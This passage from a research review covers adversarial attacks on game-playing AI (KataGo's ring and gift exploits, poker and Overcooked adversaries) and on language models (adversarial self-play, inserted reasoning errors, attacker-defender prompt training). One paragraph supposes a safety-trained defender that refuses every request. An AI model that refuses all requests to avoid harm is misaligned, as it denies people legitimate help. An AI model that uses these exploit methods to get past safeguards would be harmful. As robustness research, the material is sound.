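This is moderate evidence that Solly became more robust, but the exploiters may have had too little training to find its remaining weaknesses. Each trained for a million steps, less than 0.1% of Solly's experience of billions of hands, whereas KataGo's adversary used 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A larger exploiter network did no better, which suggests that network size wasn't the limit, but longer training might still have helped. Dewey and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on exploitability. The game is also far smaller than Go, and because it has three players, even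 an exact equilibrium strategy wouldn't guarantee that Solly avoids losses.

Solly was still exploitable in the two-player version. It won 48% of 100 hands against elite human players, which is too close to even to reveal a weakness, but only 44% of 1,000 hands against a trained exploiter, losing about 12 units per 100 hands (standard error 3).

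## Does training against each new exploit make an agent robust?

Training KataGo against a known exploit did not make it robust. The program's developer, David Wu, began this training in December 2022, after Wang and colleagues' adversary had learned to capture KataGo's rings of stones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence and two others. All three defended programs still lost to newly trained adversaries, mostly through the same mistake.

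### Three definitions of robustness

Zero exploitability is too strict a target for a Go program, because a stronger program can beat it without any trickery. Tseng and colleagues therefore use three other definitions:

- A program is human-robust if no opponent can lead it into a losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. To check this, imagine an all-knowing observer who hands the person control at chosen moments. If the person would consistently and deliberately do much better, without the benefit of hindsight, the program fails.
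- Training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computation that would train an adversary to beat the program at a given rate.
- Inference-compute robustness is how fast the program's win rate against an adversary rises as it searches more before each move.

An experiment can only put an upper limit on training-compute robustness, because someone may later find an attack that needs less computation. Repeating the program's own training would produce an equal opponent, which wins half the games, so an attack is interesting only if it takes much less computation than that training did.

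### Training on hand-made positions

Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions that contained rings. As Go players online found other kinds of ring, he added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The repaired networks stopped losing to the original adversary.

The adversary could learn as well. In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues report that further training raised its win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computation behind the defended network, but they don't give KataGo's search level there. Their detailed results do. The table shows how each KataGo network did against the ring-capturing adversary trained to beat it (Wang and colleagues trained the first two):

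| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Adversary's computation as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 97% | – | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |

The repair helped at first, but the later networks did no better than the one from May 2023. In February 2024, Wu added positions from two new adversaries. One of them had won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits, but it won only 3% against the May 2024 network. But Tseng and colleagues then produced the adversary in the last row by training an older one for another 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), less than 1% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network. The December 2023 network was already superhuman at about 64 visits, so 65,536 is far more than superhuman play requires.

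The new adversary made KataGo form a larger ring than before. It also beat the December 2023 network, so the weakness predated the February repair.

The May 2024 network is the latest one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. They didn't test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month.

### The gift attack

Another adversary found a mistake unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues started its training from an early version of the original adversary that hadn't yet learned to capture rings. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

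KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own inside the adversary's territory, for no benefit, and the adversary captures both. Recapturing would restore the board to how it was before KataGo added the stone, and the rules forbid repeating a position, so KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary then completes a second eye, which saves a group that should have died.

In a game on the project page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It offered two stones several times without harm, but the same offer at move 344 revived a large group, and another offer at move 366 turned the game in the adversary's favour.

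The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. The gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even if it could have recaptured.

More search largely prevents the mistake, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply above about 1,000 visits. After Wu added gift positions to the training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. Kellin Pelrine, the amateur who had beaten KataGo with the original ring attack, could make the gift attack work only when KataGo used a single visit per move. But he needed only three attempts to beat the December 2023 network with a large ring when it used 4,096 visits. The gift attack is therefore less of a practical threat than the ring attack, but it shows that the ring wasn't KataGo's only weakness.

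### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Hand-made positions cover only the attacks that somebody has already noticed. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting from the June 2022 network and the original adversary:

1. Train the victim until its win rate against the latest adversary stops rising. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself.
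2. Freeze the victim and train the adversary against it, giving the victim more search as the adversary improves.
3. Repeat.

The self-play games preserve the victim's ordinary skill. The victim learns from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves in games against the adversary, so those games, 18% of the total, supply about 10% of the training data. The final victim was still superhuman, although the network it started from beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

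| Round | Repair (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Each victim learned to beat the adversary it was training with, soon winning more than 95% of their games at 256 visits. But the ninth adversary won 59% of games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Counting the training it inherited from earlier adversaries, that adversary had used 26% as much computation as the victim.

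The experiment ended with an attack, so no victim trained against the ninth adversary. A tenth victim would probably have learned to beat it, as the others had learned to beat theirs. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new adversary against the ninth victim, without access to the earlier ones. This new adversary used less than 5% of the victim's computation and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

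There was no sign of cycling. With at least 16 visits, the victims generally beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest one, and the adversaries generally beat all the earlier victims. One likely reason is that the victims' training data still included games from every previous round, which served as an archive even though Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned it.

Victims that beat every past opponent were still vulnerable to the next one. The process looks more like a game in which the higher number wins than like rock-paper-scissors. Each new agent beats all its ancestors, but an agent with a higher number can still beat it.

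The comparison isn't exact, because the adversaries varied the shape of the attack instead of just making it stronger. The second adversary put a very large group inside the ring, while the fourth to sixth used small ones. The ninth used a small diamond, which KataGo surrounded with a square. A person who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all, usually by capturing the group inside before the ring runs out of liberties. The victims seem to have learned to stop each version separately.

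### Changing the network

Wu had suggested that KataGo's convolutional network causes the ring mistake. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information within a single layer. The program learned entirely from self-play and won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary, which loses to human novices and had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against one at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, where Tseng and colleagues estimate that the transformer is superhuman.

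They also built a position on an 11×11 board that Black should win. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 2%, correctly favoring Black.

The transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it got stronger. This suggests that the program learns the mistake and that more of the same training wouldn't fix it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the lack of variety in self-play is the cause. But the transformer also learned by self-play, so the experiment can't separate the effects of self-play from those of deep learning in general. They also don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the mistake.

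### Did the repairs make KataGo safer?

The best evidence that the nine rounds of training made KataGo harder to beat comes from adversaries that had no part in them. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won 97% of games against the June 2022 network at 4,096 visits. Against the ninth victim at the same search level, a new adversary trained for 1,401 GPU-days won 4%. Another, which started from the original adversary and had 2,434 GPU-days of training in total, won 5%. The amount of compute that was enough to beat KataGo in 2022 was no longer enough, and the adversary that did succeed at 4,096 visits had used more than three times as much.

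These figures depend partly on luck. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked at high search. The new adversaries had stopped improving when Tseng and colleagues ended their training, but they might have found something similar if it had continued. The adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against victims with 16 or more visits, probably because they had got stuck and not because the defence had worked, since the ninth adversary beat those victims even at high search.

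The greater effort needed to find an attack also protects KataGo less than it seems to, because once the first attacker has found an adversary, anyone can reuse it and people can learn from its games. Pelrine managed to copy one of the later ring attacks, though he needed more than 20 attempts.

The repairs achieved very little by the standard of human robustness. All nine adversaries from the rounds, both additional adversaries and the one that attacked the transformer won by capturing rings, which an amateur can easily prevent. The repairs made a working version of the attack harder to find, but they didn't correct the program's flawed judgement of rings.

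### The perfect strategy is out of reach

Every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium strategy, which can't be exploited. In Go this strategy doesn't need to be random, because both players see every move. If positions may not repeat, every game must end, so one could label each final position as a win or a loss and work backwards. A position is winning if some move leads to a position that is losing for the opponent. A player who followed these labels would never turn a winning position into a losing one.

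The proof gives no practical way to find this strategy. A 19×19 board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so it has up to 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷². An 8×8 board has at most about 10³⁰, and Wu considers even that game only "tentatively" solved.

Repeated attack and repair needs to find every kind of attack, but it doesn't need to examine every position. In the experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the repairs. Nobody knows how many versions of the ring attack remain. If there are only a few, a defender would have enough computation to continue until none were left. But if there are a thousand more, and each takes as much computation as the average of the nine attacks, finding them all would take about 14 times as much computation as the entire training of the May 2024 network.

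KataGo doesn't need to play perfectly to stop losing rings, since human players avoid the mistake without having solved Go. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less computation or getting the program to generalise from fewer of them. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while an adversary trains against it, so that the adversary has no fixed target. Population methods such as PSRO, or the regularised learning behind DeepNash, might discover the weakness with rings unaided, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test this.

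One way to find many different weaknesses is to search for them deliberately, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) does with a trained agent for simulated football. Its method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 areas and looks in each for situations where another policy would do much better than the agent. It keeps the worst situation it finds for each area and comparison policy, so the search can't focus entirely on variations of a single flaw. However, MADRID searches over game situations, and an opponent in Go would still have to steer the game into those situations.

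### Exploiters that have to play sensibly

Exploiters cause a different problem in cooperative games. An adversary that earns points by lowering its partner's score can refuse to help, and the partner learns nothing useful from this. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage because the adversary ruins its own score too.

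Suppose two players share the following payoffs:

| Agent's move | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary adversary always plays E, and the agent has no defence. Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary's strategy to be a best response to at least one strategy a partner might use. This rules out E, which is never a best response, but allows D, which is the best response to B. If the agent always plays A, the adversary can still hold the score to zero by playing D. The agent's best defence is to play A and B equally often, which guarantees an average score of 0.5.

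The restriction has no effect in a zero-sum game, because the reply that hurts the opponent most is also the best response to that opponent. Ordinary adversarial training is therefore a special case of this method.

To enforce the rule, Lauffer and colleagues give the adversary a training partner, called a manipulator, and train the adversary only to score well with it. The manipulator calculates how its behaviour will affect the adversary's next learning step, and adjusts its play so that the adversary learns habits that work badly with the agent under attack. They discard the manipulator after training.

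In Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, a self-play agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversarial partner. The agent had learned to expect both cooks to move around each other clockwise, and the adversary went anticlockwise. Either direction works if both cooks use it, as with driving on the left or the right.

Lauffer and colleagues also used such adversaries to train agents, in a game where two players score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. They then attacked the finished agents in two ways. One adversary minimised the agent's score, and the other looked for behaviour that a different partner could handle but the agent couldn't:

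| How the agent trained | Score in training | Against the score-minimising adversary | Against the other adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with the restriction | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Training against the second kind of adversary, with the restriction | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The self-play agent seemed robust until the second adversary attacked it, so one failed attack is weak evidence of robustness here too. The restricted methods did much better in the worst case, but Lauffer and colleagues tested these agents against the same kinds of adversary they had used in training, in a game far simpler than Go. The restriction also excludes clumsy or hostile partners, and an agent that works with people will meet some.

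## What happens when language models compete with each other?

Language models take part in competitive training in two ways. A model can write programs that compete against each other, in which case the programs change and the model stays the same. Or the model can be a player itself, in which case training updates its weights based on its wins and losses.

### Programs that fight over a computer's memory

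Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which short programs, called warriors, try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. The warriors share a circular memory and take turns executing one instruction each. Because the memory doesn't separate code from data, a warrior can overwrite its rival's code with an instruction that kills any process that runs it. Some warriors scatter these instructions throughout memory, some keep copying themselves, and some scan for the enemy before attacking.

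Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors against a growing line of champions:

1. The line starts with one human-written warrior.
2. The language model gets the code of an existing warrior and rewrites it, aiming for better performance.
3. The new warrior fights all the previous champions at once, in 20 battles with random starting positions.
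4. It survives if it scores higher than the best warrior of its own type. The type depends on how many parallel processes a warrior launches and how much of the memory it uses.
5. After many repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the best warrior joins the line of champions and the next round begins.

In a battle of *N* warriors over *T* time steps, the survivors share *N*/*T* points at every step. If two warriors fight and one dies halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. A warrior therefore gains both by staying alive and by killing others early.

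Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89.1% of the 294. But a typical one beat or tied with only 27.9% of them, which is over-specialisation. (Without evolution, a warrior that the language model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7%.)

Kumar and colleagues then did 96 runs of many rounds, each from a different starting warrior, and tested the champions in duels with 317 human-written warriors. Each run had trained against at most one of these, so nearly all the opponents were new to the champions. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of the human-written warriors. One warrior that the paper presents beat 80% and tied with another 4%, but it was chosen from a large number as a good example.

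### Fewer cycles with a longer memory

Kumar and colleagues also varied how many past champions a newcomer had to face. When they raised the number from one to ten, the number of rock-paper-scissors trios among the champions fell by 77%.

Some of this drop follows from the training goal. If every champion beat all its predecessors in duels, the champions would form a strict ranking and there could be no cycles. Some cycles remain because the search doesn't always succeed, and because surviving a battle against ten opponents isn't the same as beating each of them alone. The 77% drop therefore measures how well the method achieved its goal within a run, and doesn't show that the champions are harder for outsiders to exploit.

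The test against human-written warriors measures how champions perform against outsiders, and the length of the history mattered less there than one might expect. Champions became more general at every history length, even when they trained against only the latest champion. Plain self-play thus produced many more cycles but still made progress, as in Funes and Pujals's analysis of the two-number game. It had some help from memory, since each new round could use all the earlier champions as starting material, even when they no longer served as opponents.

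Champions from independent runs also became more alike in their results against the 317 human-written warriors, although their code remained just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. Part of the similarity may arise simply because warriors that beat nearly everyone must have similar results. The trend was weak and showed up only in the statistics over many runs.

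When Kumar and colleagues kept only the best warrior overall, instead of the best of each type, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

None of the experiments evolved new warriors against a finished champion alone. Doing so would be the Core War version of the attack on KataGo, and the first experiment suggests it would often work, because a thousand rewrites per target were enough to produce a group of warriors that beat nearly nine in ten human-written ones.

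### Programs that play rock-paper-scissors and poker

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, a language model takes over the step in PSRO that finds a best response to the current mixture of policies. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the opponents' source code, or a summary of it, and writes a program to beat them. It gets one attempt in the simplest version, while in another it can rewrite a losing program up to ten times. The most elaborate version uses AlphaEvolve, which evolves many programs in parallel.

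The main test was a match of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, in which a player can win by spotting patterns in the opponent's moves. The researchers ran PSRO for 20 rounds and then tested the final mixture against 43 programs written for human competitions. The table shows throws won minus throws lost, on average and against the most difficult of the 43:

| Player | Average | Worst match |
|---|---|---|
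| Gemini with AlphaEvolve | +51 | −25 |
| Gemini with rewriting, shown opponents' code | +160 | −38 |
| Gemini, one attempt, shown summaries | +130 | −67 |
| Gemini, one attempt, shown nothing about opponents | +135 | −614 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −109 | −423 |
| Language model that chooses every throw (Gemma 3, 27B) | +193 | −67 |
| ContRM, an older self-play method | +165 | −16 |

In the fourth row, Gemini did well on average without any information about its opponents, so the average probably depends heavily on material about rock-paper-scissors in its training data. The researchers accept that this data likely covered strategies for the game, and it may even have included some of the 43 programs, which date from competitions around 2000. Competition added protection against heavy losses, as the worst result improved from −614 to −67 or better when Gemini had information about its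 opponents.

The comparison with ordinary PSRO is less impressive than it looks because the neural version is a weak baseline. It did worse than random throws, which average zero. ContRM, which uses no language model, did slightly better in both columns than the version with rewriting.

Gemini also generally did better when it saw the five opposing programs with the most weight in the equilibrium, rather than only one. The equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program, as it did on the move "paper" in PSRO's second round of rock-paper-scissors. The researchers think it plausible that if Gemini saw only that program, it could write a narrow reply that lost to others.

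In 100-hand matches of Leduc poker, the AlphaEvolve version lost only 4.4 to an equilibrium strategy, and it won more against a player who always calls than the equilibrium strategy did. But the only other opponent was a player who folds whenever possible. Timbers and colleagues also found, in the same game, that losing little to an equilibrium strategy is weak evidence of low exploitability.

Readable policies are easier to check. For example, the researchers could see that their best rock-paper-scissors program combined 32 ways of predicting the opponent. But readability also helps an attacker, who can run a copy of the program and, if it contains no randomness, predict and beat every throw.

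### One model in two roles

Competition can also change the language model itself. *SPIRAL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to multi-turn zero-sum games and argues that self-play on such games encourages reasoning. This claim is about transfer to other tasks, which needs different evidence from a claim about robust play. A model could get better at mathematics by playing poker against itself and still be a poor poker player, because mathematics problems don't test whether an opponent could exploit its play.

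Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, use competition to deal with a particular weakness. A language model that can solve a problem on its own often fails if someone inserts a mistake into its partial solution, because it carries on from the mistake. Li and colleagues train one model in two roles:

1. The model solves a mathematics problem correctly.
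2. In the role of polluter, it rewrites a short passage of that solution, about a tenth of the text, so that it contains an error.
3. In the role of agent, it continues from the altered passage and gives a final answer.
4. The agent scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the polluter scores the opposite.

The roles share the same weights and take turns learning, five updates at a time. The full method, which Li and colleagues call GASP, also gives the agent examples of how to recover. The model receives the original passage with the altered one and writes a short correction. The agent then learns to produce this correction when given only the altered passage.

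Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-5 inserted the errors, so each model faced a polluter it hadn't trained with. On problems the models could reliably solve without interference, accuracy with inserted errors rose from 12–15% before training to 96–99% after. Accuracy without inserted errors also rose, by 5 to 12 percentage points.

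### Does the opponent have to learn?

Li and colleagues also tried versions with parts of the method removed or replaced. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after GPT-5 had inserted an error, this time on the full benchmark:

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Self-play without correction examples | 26 | 20 | 29 | 34 |
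| GASP with a polluter that doesn't learn | 31 | 23 | 33 | 40 |
| GASP with corrections written by GPT-5 | 36 | 27 | 39 | 46 |
| GASP with GPT-5 as the polluter | 74 | 75 | 78 | 83 |
| GASP | 79 | 80 | 81 | 86 |

Self-play alone accounts for a fairly small part of the gain. The full gain also required correction examples in the model's own words. Li and colleagues think the wording matters because GPT-5's corrections are text that the smaller model would rarely write, so imitating them is harder and disturbs its other abilities more.

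The opponent's strength seems to matter more than its ability to adapt. GPT-5 didn't learn during training either, yet the models that trained against it came within five points of GASP. Letting the polluter learn may therefore help mainly by removing the need for a stronger model. GASP's small lead is still encouraging, because the models that trained against GPT-5 had practised against the same polluter used to test them.

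GPT-5 was a new opponent, but it worked from a prompt and didn't learn from the agent's failures. The repaired KataGo networks also did well against opponents that weren't adapting to them. A stricter test would freeze the finished agent and train a new polluter against it. These results, like those for the two program-writing methods, come from the team that developed the method.

### When neither role can learn

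Li and colleagues report that the agent almost never recovered at the start of training, which left it little to learn from. Cartlidge would recognise this as disengagement. The learning method, GRPO, makes the agent try each altered solution 64 times and compares the attempts. If *R* is an attempt's score, its effect on the weights is proportional to

(*R* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

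If only one of 64 attempts succeeds, it gets a value of 7.9 and each failure gets −0.13. If all 64 fail, every value is zero and the agent learns nothing. The polluter learns by the same kind of comparison, so it learns nothing if all its alterations fool the agent.

If an agent recovers once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 64 attempts has a 6% chance of containing a success. But the untrained models recovered in 7% to 15% of cases on the tests. At those rates, at least 99% of groups would contain a success if all the problems were equally hard. The shortage of successes must therefore come from problems much harder than average, which is possible because the training problems came from MATH, a more difficult set than GSM8K.

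Unlike Cartlidge's remedy of reduced virulence, which restrains the stronger side, the correction examples help the weaker side directly, so they can work even when the agent loses every time.

Li and colleagues also observed forgetting in a small maze experiment. An agent that already knew the way to the goal from one starting point had to learn to reach it from a misleading one. The agent partly forgot the original route when it learned only from success and failure, but not when it had examples of how to get back to that route.

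### Impossible tasks and easy rewards

A role that invents tasks for another can cause disengagement just by maximizing its reward. It does best by setting unsolvable problems if it earns points when the solver fails, and trivial ones if it earns points when the solver succeeds. Li and colleagues reduce the risk of unsolvable problems by letting this role, the polluter, change only part of a solution, so that the original question and its correct answer stay the same. They also train only on questions that the model initially solved four times out of four. The polluter is instructed to make its errors plausible, but its reward doesn't depend on whether they are.

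Two roles of one model might also settle into a mediocre stable state. Suppose the polluter always used the same phrase when it inserted an error, and the agent learned to distrust any passage containing it. The agent would look robust without checking any mathematics. The polluter would gain by dropping the phrase, so this shouldn't last, but it could if the polluter rarely tried anything else. The test with GPT-5 is good evidence that this didn't happen here, since GPT-5 had no reason to use the same phrase.

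The risk may be greater in safety training, where an attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and a defender learns to respond safely. Both keep learning in online self-play, so the defender practises on more than a fixed list of attacks. But the defender can avoid every harmful answer by refusing every request. All attacks then score zero, the attacker stops learning, and the defender is useless as a model. The designer can prevent this by also rewarding helpful answers to harmless requests. This argument is by analogy with the older failures and is not based on measurements.

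Attacks can also become less varied. An attacker that finds one successful trick gains nothing from finding a second until the defender learns to resist the first. The defender may then learn to resist separate tricks one at a time, as KataGo apparently did with differently shaped rings. To test for this, researchers could freeze the defender and train several new attackers from different starting points.

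### Attacks that look different and attacks that work differently

Researchers who look for harmful prompts often use methods that deliberately collect varied attacks, but most of these methods keep the target fixed. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) study how to preserve variety when both sides evolve. They used small neural networks instead of language models and tested them in three simple games: Pong, a chase between a cat and a mouse, and a chase with two pursuers and two evaders.

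The two sides take turns evolving against 50 fixed opponents from the other side. Anne and colleagues compared ways of choosing those 50 from about a thousand candidates. The original method uses an image-recognition network to pick opponents whose games look different from each other. A new method, called Ranking, first has every candidate play the other side's previous 50. It then groups candidates by which of these they do well or badly against, and picks the best from each group.

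After 20 runs of each method, the final players from all the runs competed in one tournament. Picking opponents that looked different worked about as well as picking them at random, while Ranking produced stronger players in all three games. The best cat from a typical Ranking run caught 57% of the mice, compared with 42% for the original method. This suggests that a set of prompts for attacking language models may cover many topics and styles but still test only a few weaknesses, though results from games like Pong aren't enough to establish that.

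The tournament also showed how little variety there was. Anne and colleagues counted how many opponents it takes to beat every member of a set of 50 at least once. The typical number was never more than three, and in the original method's cat-and-mouse runs, one mouse was enough to escape all 50 cats.

Even with Ranking, every player lost to at least one opponent in the tournament, but Ranking's cats did much better as a group. In a typical run, each of about 4,000 mice, most of them from other runs, lost to at least one of the 50 cats. This helps only if someone can tell which mouse is coming and choose the right cat.
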